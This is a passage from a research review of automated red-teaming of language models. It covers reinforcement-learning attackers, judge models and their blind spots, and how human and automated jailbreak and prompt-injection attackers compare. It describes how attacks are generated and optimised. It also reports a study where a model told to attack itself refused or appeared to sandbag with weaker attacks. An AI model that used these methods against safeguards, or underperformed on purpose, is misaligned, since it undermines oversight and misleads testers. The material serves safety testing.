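Beutel and colleagues tried to get the high success rates of reinforcement learning without the collapse that Perez's team had seen. Their attacker was about the size of GPT-3.5, and their target was GPT-4 Turbo. During training the attacker makes five attempts at each goal, with its earlier attempts in view. The reward for each attempt is a product:

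R = R_success × R_example × R_different × R_length

For the exercise goal, R_success is the judge's probability that the answer urges daily exercise. R_example measures how similar the attack is to the plain seed and applies only to the first attempt. Because the seeds vary, R_example helps keep attacks on different goals distinct. R_length lowers the reward for long attacks, since adding irrelevant text is an easy way to make an attack look different.

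R_different applies from the second attempt onwards:

R_different = 1 − max sim(s(pₜ), s(p_T)), taken over all earlier attempts t < T

Here p_T is the new attack and pₜ is an earlier one. The function s takes an attack's embedding and removes the part that reflects the goal, leaving mostly style and tactics. Without this step, all five attempts would look similar whatever approach they took, because they are all about exercise. The function sim measures the similarity of two such embeddings, and the maximum picks out the earlier attempt most like the new one.

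Multiplying the terms keeps the reward low for an attack that does well on only one of them. For example, an attack might have a 90% chance of success but be almost a copy of an earlier one, with a similarity of 0.95. If we ignore length and some rescaling, its reward is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. A new approach with a 60% chance of success and a similarity of 0.5 gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, nearly seven times as much.

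The researchers tested several attackers that tried to get unsafe answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The success rates below are the share of attacks that succeeded, as scored by OpenAI's moderation classifier. A higher variety score means the attacks differ more from one another.

| Attacker | Success rate | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.24 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 |
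| Reward for meeting specific goals and staying near the seed | 89% | 0.11 |
| The same, plus a reward for differing in style from earlier attacks | 79% | 0.14 |

The extra terms recovered a good part of the lost variety with a moderate loss of success, but the attacks mostly stopped following their assigned goals. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the answers met those goals, the success rate was only 15% for the attacker in the third row and 3% for those trained over several attempts. In this task, R_success was the average of the goal's own criterion and the general moderation score. The moderation score was easier to raise, so the attackers learned to raise it and did little to meet the criterion. A team could therefore start with hundreds of carefully varied goals and end up testing far fewer.

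The problem didn't arise with planted instructions such as the exercise attack, where the goal's criterion was the only measure of success. There the full method succeeded 35% of the time, against 2% without reinforcement learning. What to include in the reward is therefore one of the most important choices people make in the procedure. Beutel and colleagues also report that small changes to the reward, and even repeated runs with the same reward, gave quite different results.

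### Two attackers from 2026

Most of these attackers work on the kinds of goal their designers had in mind. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, wanted an attacker that could pursue any goal stated in plain words, including kinds not covered in its training. Their system, developed at NVIDIA, first uses a large model to expand each goal into specific examples, ways of disguising the request and a scoring guide for the judge. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, then learns to write attacks from this material. It gets a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output the system can't read as an attack.

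The researchers trained the attacker on 15 goals, mostly insults, slurs and other offensive text, and tested it against two small open models. Its average success rate on these familiar goals rose from 34% before training to 85%. They also tried six unfamiliar goals involving code, such as getting the target to write malware or use software packages that don't exist. On these, the same attacker improved only from 21% to 29%, and the best version reached 38%. A judge model scored the familiar goals, while fixed programs scored the unfamiliar ones, so the gains over the untrained model are more informative than the gap between 85% and 38%. Some skill carried over to new kinds of harm, but the gains were much smaller than on the familiar goals.

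For some unfamiliar goals, no attack succeeded, because the large model had changed the details of the goals while expanding them. For example, if "urge daily exercise" became "encourage a healthy lifestyle", the attacker might get the target to recommend vegetables, and the scoring program, still checking for exercise, would record a failure. A person who compared the expanded goals with the originals could catch this. Training also didn't make the attacks more varied. An added reward for variety improved some runs but made others collapse.

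*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns which instructions to give an attacker model, without changing the model itself. The system, built at the bank Capital One, starts from 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics that an earlier team had gathered from the internet. In each trial it draws 500 random combinations of a request and a tactic. A very small neural network predicts how well each would work, and the attacker writes a prompt from the most promising one. After the judge scores the target's answer, the network updates its predictions. A single setting controls the balance between exploring uncertain combinations and favoring those that have done well.

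The researchers ran 10,000 trials with each version against a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 2024. Random mixing produced 876 successes from 864 different requests. The exploring version produced 1,552 successes from 1,321 requests, with about the same spread of topics. The version tuned for success produced 4,500 successes from only 1,052 requests, and these were closer together in topic. It had about five times as many successes as random mixing but used only about a fifth more requests, so the number of successes alone overstates how much more it found. The exploring version shows that learning from success doesn't have to narrow a search, though it produced fewer successes than the tuned version.

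Both versions can only recombine requests and tactics that the earlier team collected online, so they will never draw one that nobody had posted by then. Zymet and colleagues see value in rival systems that develop tactics from scratch. A single run also took between 70 and 120 hours of graphics-card time.

### When the attacker refuses

All these methods assume that the attacker writes what it is told to. But most widely available chat models have had safety training, which teaches them to refuse requests for threats or incitement. Refusals are likely to cluster in the most sensitive categories, so a team that tested its system only on goals as mild as daily exercise would never notice the problem.

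Suppose a team gives an attacker model 100 goals on one sensitive subject. The model refuses 60 of them and writes attacks for the other 40, of which 20 succeed. The success rate is 20% over all the goals but 50% over the attacks that reached the target, and nobody knows how the target would have handled attacks for the other 60 goals. If the team reports the 20%, the target looks safer than it is, because refusals caused by the attacker's safety training are counted as failed attacks.

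The best recent evidence comes from Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*. They separated the job of working out why an attack failed from the job of proposing the next one. For each job, they used either the target itself, in the session where it had just been attacked, or a separate session of the same model. The targets were AI agents doing simulated work in telecoms, office workflows, customer records and code. An attack counted as successful only if a program confirmed that the agent had carried out the malicious goal.

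| Who diagnoses the failure | Who proposes the next attack | Tasks in which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% |
| Target | Separate session | 63.2% |
| Target | Target | 46.2% |

The target was good at diagnosis, probably because it still had the instructions, tool results and reasoning that led to its decision. When the researchers removed that reasoning, later attacks succeeded 6 to 17 percentage points less often. But when the target also had to turn its diagnosis into a new attack, the success rate fell 17 points, and the share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%.

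Refusals don't explain the whole drop. In the agent software OpenClaw, GPT-5.1's refusal rate rose from almost zero to 84%. In OpenAI's own agent software, the same model refused only 3.6% of tasks, yet the success rate for openly malicious requests still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. The model kept proposing attacks, but they were weaker. Kang and colleagues say this is consistent with sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than one could), but that behaviour alone can't show a motive. For a tester this may be worse than open refusal, because a program can count refusals, but a weak attack looks just like a good one that the target resisted.

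Gemini 3.1 Pro refused in 71% to 80% of tasks in all three arrangements. It was also the hardest model to attack with openly malicious requests, which succeeded about 43% of the time in the best arrangement, compared with about 86% for GPT-5.1. Each model in this study attacked itself, so Gemini's lower rate may be partly due to its refusing to attack, and doesn't establish that it is the safer model.

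These results don't show how often safety-trained attackers refuse in general, because red-teamers don't usually ask a model to attack itself in the middle of its work. The gap also seems smaller for a newer model. On a selection of tasks with GPT-5.5, the target's own proposals did only 2.4 to 10.6 points worse than those from a separate session. The paper doesn't give the number of tasks behind each rate, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

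The easiest remedy is to report refusals separately for each category, which at least makes the gap visible. Moving the attacker to a separate session is also easy, and it almost eliminated refusals for GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw, but not for Gemini.

A more thorough remedy is to use an attacker model without safety training, as Beutel and colleagues did for this reason. Developers can keep such versions of their own models, but outsiders usually have to use open models, which may be weaker attackers. Anyone who has a capable model that refuses nothing also has to guard it, since a criminal could use it to write the same material.

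Retraining is another option. Padmakumar and colleagues started from a safety-trained model to show that reinforcement learning can turn it into an effective attacker. Retraining takes computing power and access to the model's weights, and the finished attacker needs the same safeguards. Training it to succeed may also narrow the range of what it writes.

The team can also ask people to write whatever the attacker model refuses to write. People can draw on their own knowledge and invention, but the refused material probably includes the most disturbing parts of the test, which using a model was supposed to spare people from writing.

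## How the judging model limits what can be found

When a model writes the attacks, a model usually judges the answers too, because there are too many for people to read. At one minute each, one person would need more than four working years to read the half a million replies that Perez and colleagues collected. Methods that learn from the target's answers also need a verdict before each new step, so waiting for a human judge would slow the search.

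The judge has to exist before the attack starts. Perez and colleagues assumed they already had a program that could recognise harmful replies, such as a classifier for offensive language or a short script that searches for social security numbers. Neither would flag polite but dangerous medical advice. An attacker trained on these verdicts would get no reward for the question that led to that advice, so training would steer it towards other questions.

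*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) criticises this assumption, arguing that language models often fail in ways nobody defined in advance. It proposes sampling the target's answers first, using them to decide what counts as a failure, and only then building a classifier and attacking. This gives people a chance to notice unexpected failures, but only those that appear in the first sample.

Much larger systems have the same limit. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with roughly as much computing power as it used for reinforcement learning on its recent main models. When GPT-Red attempts a jailbreak, its reward depends on how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible for the specific violation it is attempting. An answer that is harmful in another way would earn little. Padmakumar and colleagues tried using the target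 as the judge. If a target gives bad advice because nothing in its training marked that advice as harmful, it may well approve the same advice when judging.

### Kinds of judge

When the judging model misses a harmful answer, the target looks safer than it is, and when it labels a harmless answer harmful, the attack looks stronger than it is.

The simplest judge is a keyword rule that only checks for refusal phrases. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared one with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 answers. The rule matched the experts' verdict 62% of the time and counted 53% of the failed attacks as successes. GPT-4, prompted as a judge, matched it 92% of the time and counted only 5% of the failed attacks as successes. Both missed 13% of the real successes. Simple programs work much better when the harm is a definite event, such as an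 agent deleting a folder, but they can't determine whether advice is dangerous.

Trained classifiers learn from examples people have labelled, so they recognise whatever those labels covered. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, points out a weakness in studies that reuse classifiers for toxic language, which is that an answer can be abusive without helping with a harmful request, or give dangerous help in a calm tone.

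A prompted judge is a general language model with written instructions. It is easy to adapt, but its verdicts can depend heavily on the wording. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply them to six models' answers to 400 requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's share varied by only 2 points. Verdicts on copyright varied most, by almost 40 points. The experiment had no human labels, so it cannot show which version is right. Scores can also vary with the judging model. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) reports that three leading models gave the same therapy answers average scores of 0.67, 0.77 and 0.86.

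More structured instructions seem to help. Mu compared six published judges on two sets of human-labelled answers, all in English and mostly from models that are now old. The best judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer deals with each. It agreed with people on 92% of one set and 95% of the other. JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed with people on 85.5% of the second set, but only 65% of the answers it flagged were real successes. Most attacks in that set had failed, so a judge that never flagged anything would have scored 78%. (Judges can also refuse to work. Mu ran the prompted ones on an uncensored model to reduce this.)

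Some teams have a panel of judges vote. Requiring more votes to flag an answer cuts false alarms but misses more harmful answers, as *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026) found with six judges. Voting also can't correct errors that the judges share. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, calibrated a panel against human labels and still found that model judges tended to flag safe answers. They also prepared 12 attacks but left out of the results one that relied on deceptive framing, because the automated judging couldn't handle it.

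### Unfamiliar attacks and subtle harms

A judge may fail on answers that look different from those it learned from, even when the harm is the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and had a model retell them as stories. A human annotator gave the stories the same labels as the originals. Yet the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful answers when they were retold, up from 12%, and ShieldGemma missed 70%, up from half. Llama Guard missed slightly fewer but raised more false alarms. The sample was small, and HarmBench's increase amounts to 12 answers. When the researchers altered answers to mislead the judges, WildGuard, the most accurate of the four on the original answers, labeled every harmful one safe.

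*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges on answers that attacks had drawn from open models, using 6,642 human labels. On a balanced sample, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges did only slightly better on average. The test was harder than judging all the answers would have been, because people labelled only those that another judge had already flagged, which removed most of the easily judged plain refusals. Among the suspicious-looking answers that remained, the judges were bad at telling real successes from false alarms. The study can't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed.

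*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) has better evidence on misses. Its team labelled 600 jailbreak attempts by hand and found that the automated judge had missed 23.6% of the successful ones. It missed 33% in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity. If equal numbers of attacks had succeeded in the two fields, the judge would have counted about 67 in biology for every 89 in cybersecurity, and biology would have looked safer than it was. The labellers weren't specialists in these subjects, so they may have made mistakes too.

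Judging models also have trouble with harms that are new to them. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges 194 prompts containing slang or references from after July 2024, near the end of the judges' training data. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term improved the judges' F1 score, which reflects both misses and false alarms, by about 10%, but someone has to know the term before they can explain it.

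Changing the definition of harm worked less well. Alloula and colleagues wrote new rules that should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts on a multilingual set of prompts, but the judges changed only about 5%. When the researchers presented the same rules as a way of sorting prompts into classes 1 and 2, without mentioning safety, the judges changed more than twice as many. So the judges could apply the rules, but when the task was about safety they mostly kept to the idea of harm they had learned in training. A company that adds a new harm to its judge's instructions therefore can't assume the judge will flag it.

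Some harms are hard to judge because they depend on tone and on what a vulnerable person needs. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared model judges with human judges on chatbot conversations with deluded or distressed users. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models and humans agreed at 0.74 to 0.86 on safety but only 0.17 to 0.57 on empathy.

Raw percentages can overstate agreement. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of counselling answers, but the agreement score was only 0.33 to 0.39 after correcting for chance. Two raters who each label a random 85% of answers harmful will still agree about 75% of the time.

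Newer judges still make mistakes. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched people's safety verdicts on 89.7% of 300 interactions. That figure may be too high, because the people inspected the disagreements case by case instead of labelling everything blind.

### What the errors do to a count and to a search

Suppose a target gives 10,000 answers in a familiar category of harm, and 2% of them are harmful. The judge catches 80% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. In a subtler category, the rates of harmful answers and false alarms are the same, but the judge catches only 20% of the harmful answers.

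| | Familiar category | Subtle category |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful answers | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 294 | 294 |
| All flags | 454 | 334 |
| Share of flags that are right | 35% | 12% |

In the familiar category, the judge flags about 4.5% of answers, more than twice the true rate. Most of the flags are wrong because there are 49 harmless answers for every harmful one. In the subtle category, it flags 3.3%, which also looks like an overcount, so the team can't tell from the total that the judge missed 160 of the 200 harmful answers.

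If a team knows its judge's error rates, it can correct the count. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers it passes. For the familiar category, the formula gives (0.0454 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02, or 2%, which is the true rate. But a team that also assumed 80% sensitivity in the subtle category would get 0.44%, less than a quarter of the true rate. The correction also adjusts only the count and doesn't identify the missed answers, so developers can't use them for training.

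A search guided by this judge would drift away from the subtle category. Suppose it starts with equal numbers of attempts in both categories, then divides each new round in proportion to the flags from the previous one. After five rounds, 82% of the attempts would be in the familiar category, even though the target fails equally often in both. Improving the attacks speeds up the drift. Each percentage-point increase in the rate of real harm raises the flagged rate by 0.77 points in the familiar category but only 0.17 in the subtle one, so an attacker gets little reward for improving at subtle harm.

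A grid like the one in Rainbow Teaming would keep the search working on both categories. But with 88% of the flags in the subtle category wrong, the prompt the grid saved there could easily be one that draws a harmless answer.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found signs that real searches exploit judges' mistakes. One attack generates many answers and selects the one that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the researchers corrected for false alarms, and the lowest afterwards. Human ratings of harm also hardly rose with more rounds of optimisation.

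Designers can filter out some of these shortcuts, but someone has to notice each one first. Wallace and colleagues rejected attacks that already contained forbidden material and asked only for a superficial change to it, such as a translation. The answers could have scored as harmful while telling the user nothing new.

### Judging by hand at DEF CON

In August 2024, DEF CON held its second generative red-team event, where a panel of people judged every report. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports. Each report had to show that the model broke the claims in its documentation. The panel, whose members worked in fields such as AI safety, computer security and law, asked whether the flaw mattered, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted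 the documentation.

The organisers call each decision a "mini-peer review". To save time, the judges made quick checks first and sent most reports back at that stage, usually because the report showed an isolated example of a known failure instead of a systematic flaw.

The judges also changed the rules as they learned. *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, by AI Village, which hosted the event, describes the changes after the first half day. The organisers raised the main bounty to $500, added a $50 bounty for single prompts that worked, and rejudged all the reports. Most of the $50 bounties went to jailbreaks, so the organisers stopped paying that bounty for jailbreaks.

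*How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes the best single report, by a researcher at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The researcher got the model to give legal advice and summarise laws that didn't exist. The documentation hadn't mentioned legal advice. A judge with a fixed list of harms would probably have passed these polite, helpful-looking answers, but the panel accepted them as a flaw and changed the documentation.

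McGregor and colleagues found that automated scoring without human labels was "more confusing than useful". The improvement they most wanted was a way for participants to label the model's answers by hand. They did see a use for tools that search for possible flaws, which people could then investigate. CSET (2024) likewise found that automation saves time when testers run a prompt repeatedly, but it can't determine which kinds of failure to look for.

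Human judging also had limits. The panel struggled with answers in Japanese and Korean, so from the second day the organisers accepted only English. Some verdicts depended on what the user intended, or on laws and taboos that differ between countries. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the panel coped partly because the participants had similar backgrounds, and that a more varied public would have needed more kinds of expert.

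### When a model judge is good enough

Human raters disagree too. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), the correlation between two people's safety ratings of the same item was only 0.41, compared with 0.49 between a person's rating and the model judge's. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, reports agreement of 0.77 among trained clinicians and at least that much between clinicians and model judges. People also tire, and reading harmful answers can distress them. The DEF CON judges worked all weekend on 200 reports, and an attacker model could produce more than that in minutes.

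These are good reasons to use model judges for harms that people have already described carefully. But model judges tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when all the other judges were wrong about an answer, the remaining one was usually wrong too. People with similar backgrounds can also share a blind spot, but a human panel can bring in someone who knows more, as the DEF CON judges did with legal experts.

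A team can measure its judge's accuracy by having people label a sample of answers, preferably without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample has to include answers that the judge passed. Wallace and colleagues replayed a set of human-written attacks against GPT-5.6, and a person who inspected the only recorded success found that it was a grading mistake. Checking only recorded successes can catch this kind of mistake, but it can't reveal successful attacks that the judge missed.

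Measuring how often a judge misses harmful answers takes a large sample when harm is rare. If 2% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 harmful ones. A judge that catches 16 of them might have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 58% to 92%. False alarms need careful measurement too. If the judge in the familiar category wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers instead of 3%, the same 454 flags would imply a true harm rate of 3.3%, and at 4% they would imply 0.7%. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 harmless answers.

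The sample should also match the test. A judge that does well on violent crime may do badly on self-harm, and one that agrees with American raters may not agree with Indian ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that one calibration fits every model in a comparison. Labels used to improve a judge's instructions can't also be used to test it fairly, so *K-Bench* (2026), another mental-health test, sets some of its transcripts aside for a final check.

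How much error is acceptable depends on the purpose. When the judge in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) disagreed with clinicians, it most often rated an answer as having a high potential for harm when they rated it as best practice. That may be fine for a first screening, since it mainly means extra reading. To compare two versions of a model, a team needs a judge whose errors are similar for both and clearly smaller than the difference between them. To call a category safe, the team needs a judge with high sensitivity in that category, measured on current attacks. A large labelled sample isn't enough to find harms that nobody has described if the labellers follow the same definition as the judge. Someone also has to read unflagged answers without a checklist.

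## Success rates of human and automated attackers

Even with a perfect judge, the success rates of people and models may measure different things. A company can run an attacker model once or a thousand times, and it can hire one tester or open a contest to hundreds. Published comparisons rarely match the effort on each side, and their results range from a large advantage for people to a large advantage for automation.

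### Twenty-nine shared scenarios

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, is one of the most direct comparisons of human and automated attackers. It tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (planted instructions). The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

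Some of these attacks came from an online contest with over 500 participants and others from an automated search. Both used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks for AI agents. Each scenario combined one task and one malicious goal with a particular model and defence. In the search, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, eight at a time, and another model rated each new one from 1 to 10. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. The contest and the search shared 29 scenarios.

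| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All contestants together | 100% |
| Best contestant who tried every scenario | 75% |
| Automated search, one run | 69% |

Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them beat the search by about two scenarios (22 against 20), which could easily be luck, and the search beat the other two.

The 100% is harder to interpret because up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search had one run. Nasr and colleagues found that the search's results varied a lot between runs and expected restarts to improve them significantly. People also divided their effort unevenly. Someone who gave up on a scenario after three attempts counts as having failed it, so the 75% may understate what the best contestant could do.

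The contest rules also made attacking harder for people in other ways. To score, an attack had to make the agent complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while the search needed only the attacker's. In the paper's main results, the researchers counted human attacks by the easier standard, but the contestants had been aiming for the harder one. The organisers also paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge and deducted a point for every token (a word or part of a word) from a score of 5,000. This gave contestants a reason to avoid long prompts that might have worked sooner.

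All the goals were actions, such as sending an email to the wrong person, and a program could usually check whether the agent had carried them out. The results therefore show little about whether human or automated attackers are better at getting a model to write hateful or dangerous text, which may require knowing what would hurt someone.

### How pooling raises a success rate

Extra attackers raise a success rate in the same way as extra tries. If each of *k* independent attackers has a chance *p* of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one of them does is

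1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a hundred people each have a 5% chance of success, at least one of them will succeed 99.4% of the time, and 23 such people are enough to match a search that succeeds 69% of the time. Most of the contestants could therefore have been poor attackers even though their joint score was perfect. In the challenges protected by a defence called MELON, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any model, but people still found 69 attacks that worked.

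The same formula applies to automated search. Three independent runs with a 69% success rate would reach 97% (1 − 0.31³) if every scenario were equally hard. But failures cluster on hard scenarios, so 97% is an upper bound. If each run had a 97% chance of success on 60% of the scenarios and a 27% chance on the rest, the average would still be 69%, but three runs would reach only 84%. If every run broke the same 20 of the 29 scenarios, extra runs would add nothing.

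The search's other results suggest that difficulty varied widely. In a wider set of AgentDojo tests, it succeeded in every scenario against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, but in only 47% against GPT-5 Mini with a defence called spotlighting. It usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Nasr and colleagues suspected that running more searches in parallel would help more than making each one longer.

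Attackers can succeed more often just by repeating the same request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model from 2023, 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, their judge scored at least one answer as a success. In another team's earlier study, 31% of the same requests worked on a single try, and most jailbreak methods scored below 60% against that model with about 50 tries. The judges differed slightly, and some of the requests were fairly innocent, but anyone who allows an attacker many tries should first check how well plain repetition does.

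The developer of a popular product should care whether anyone can break it, because many people will attack it. A team choosing between hiring one expert and paying for one automated run needs the individual success rates instead, which were close in the 29 scenarios.

### Scripts and manual attempts on Crucible

A much larger set of records seems to favour automation. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 days of activity on Crucible, a free practice site run by the security company Dreadnode. A typical challenge is to get a protected model to reveal a secret string. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges.

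The study counts one user's work on one challenge as a single case, however many attempts the user made. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of cases with some automation and in 47.6% of cases without. Of the 347 cases with automation, 160 were purely automated and had a 76.9% success rate. The other 187 mixed scripts with manual work and had a 63.1% success rate. Fewer than 2% of individual attempts succeeded.

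Mulla and colleagues classified sessions as manual or automated from the logs afterwards, because nobody had recorded how users were working at the time. They treated sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and those of ten or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and two language models to sort the less obvious ones. One language model flagged 580 sessions as automated and the other flagged 881. The researchers counted a session as automated if either model flagged it, and acknowledge that this probably mislabelled some manual sessions.

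These rules also mix the effect of automation with the effect of persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8, so a person typing for ten minutes is often compared with a script that ran for hours. Some of the gap in success rates is presumably due to the number of attempts rather than to who or what wrote them.

Users also chose their own method. The study's figures for each challenge suggest that those who automated did not pick easier ones. If they had solved each challenge at the rate of people working by hand, they would have solved about 48% of their cases, almost exactly the manual average. A more likely explanation for their higher success rate is that people who can write a script, and care enough to do so, are better or more determined attackers. The lower rate for mixed work may have a similar cause, since people who turn to a script after failing by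 hand are probably facing a challenge they find hard.

Successful attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. This doesn't show that people are faster at the same problem, because someone who quickly solves a challenge by hand has no reason to write a script.

Most importantly, the study doesn't compare human with model authors. It counts an attack as automated whether the script sends prompts written by a model, a person's own list, or hundreds of small variations on a person's idea. In one successful session, a script made 614 attempts to get a hidden table out of a database. The attempts varied systematically, but the logs don't record who thought of the approach. The results are therefore better evidence for trying many variations than for having a model invent them.

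Human contests can include automated work. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reports on a red-teaming challenge that let participants use attack strings already generated by an optimisation program. Attacks that relied mainly on these strings succeeded more often than any other family of techniques, the best of which had a 17.2% success rate. An overall success rate for "human" attackers in such a contest would include these attacks.

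### Human conversations against single prompts in 2024

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, August 2024) did more than any other study to establish people's advantage over automated attacks. Experienced red-teamers attacked versions of a small Llama 3 model with different defences, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, as their goals. The researchers also ran six automated attacks and counted them as succeeding on a request if any of the six worked.

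| Defence | People | Six automated attacks pooled | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |

The automated attacks made RR and LAT look about equally safe, but people broke LAT on far more requests. A developer who relied on the automated rates would have badly misjudged both defences.

People could hold a conversation with the target model, while every automated attack had to work in a single message, and this was the biggest difference between them. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. Each person had up to 30 minutes per request with no limit on messages, and up to three people could try the same request. People could also change how random the model's answers were. The automated attacks ran with their default settings, but two of them had access to the model's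 internal workings, which people lacked.

Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human red-teaming is superior. They add that the human work cost orders of magnitude more, so the result might have been different with equal budgets.

The judging does not seem to have favoured human attackers. GPT-4o, the judge model, often accepted partial or irrelevant answers to automated attacks, so human reviewers checked every success it reported. For human attacks, it rejected between 6% and 12% of the successes that reviewers had approved, and the researchers excluded those. If GPT-4o had been the only judge, the gap between human and automated success rates would probably have looked smaller.

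The researchers also used 43 questions to test a model from which they had tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge. People's success rate at recovering answers was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the pooled automated attacks. Most of these people had no biological training, so their advantage came from persuading the model to answer rather than from knowing the subject. The team dropped the 30-minute limit because the task was so difficult.

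### Later automated attackers

Automated attackers could soon hold conversations. *AJAR* (2026) compares two of them on 200 HarmBench requests. An existing system, X-Teaming, succeeded on 65% and the new one, AJAR, on 76%. These rates are similar to those of Li's red-teamers, but the targets were different, so the similarity doesn't show that the new attackers are as good as people.

The results also give a real example of pooling. AJAR broke 47 requests that X-Teaming didn't, and X-Teaming broke 25 that AJAR didn't. Together they broke 177 of the 200, or 88.5%, compared with an expected 91.6% if their failures had been independent. The attackers therefore tended to fail on the same requests, though far less often than if one had duplicated the other.

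Other rates for automated conversations are much lower. In *FERRET* (2026), people labelled 1,000 examples and judged 27.4% of them to be successful attacks. That rate isn't comparable with *AJAR*'s, because *FERRET* counts individual attacks and *AJAR* counts requests. On single-message examples, FERRET succeeded only 6% of the time.

Automated attacks have also improved in ways other than conversation. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to attack circuit breakers, a type of defence that Li and colleagues call RR, and succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests they tested. In 2024, people had succeeded on 51.7% and the six older automated attacks on 8.3%. The comparison shows that the low automated rates of 2024 came from weak attacks. It doesn't show that people had reached their limit, because the later attacker had far more computing power and adapted to the defence, while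 Li's red-teamers had half an hour per request.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (May 2025) says that the best attacker models perform on par with experienced human red-teamers, citing work by Kritz and colleagues from the same year. Results from Nasr's 29 scenarios, published in October 2025, are roughly consistent with this when models are compared with individual people, but not when they are compared with a crowd.

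### Comparisons from 2026

The strongest result for a model comes from OpenAI's GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues took test environments from a 2025 prompt-injection challenge, removed the attacks people had written for them, and had GPT-Red write new ones. On average, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded substantially more often than the human ones, and more often than those of GPT-5.5 without GPT-Red's special training. Wallace and colleagues caution in a footnote that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than people at everything.

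Both sides attacked the same environments, which is an improvement on earlier comparisons, but their resources were unequal. GPT-Red had been through very expensive training, much of it on prompt injection. The human attacks came from a finished contest, so the people who wrote them could no longer revise one that failed. The result is good evidence that a developer with OpenAI's resources can beat a fixed set of human attacks on this kind of task. It doesn't show how a specialist would do against the same targets with a few days to work.

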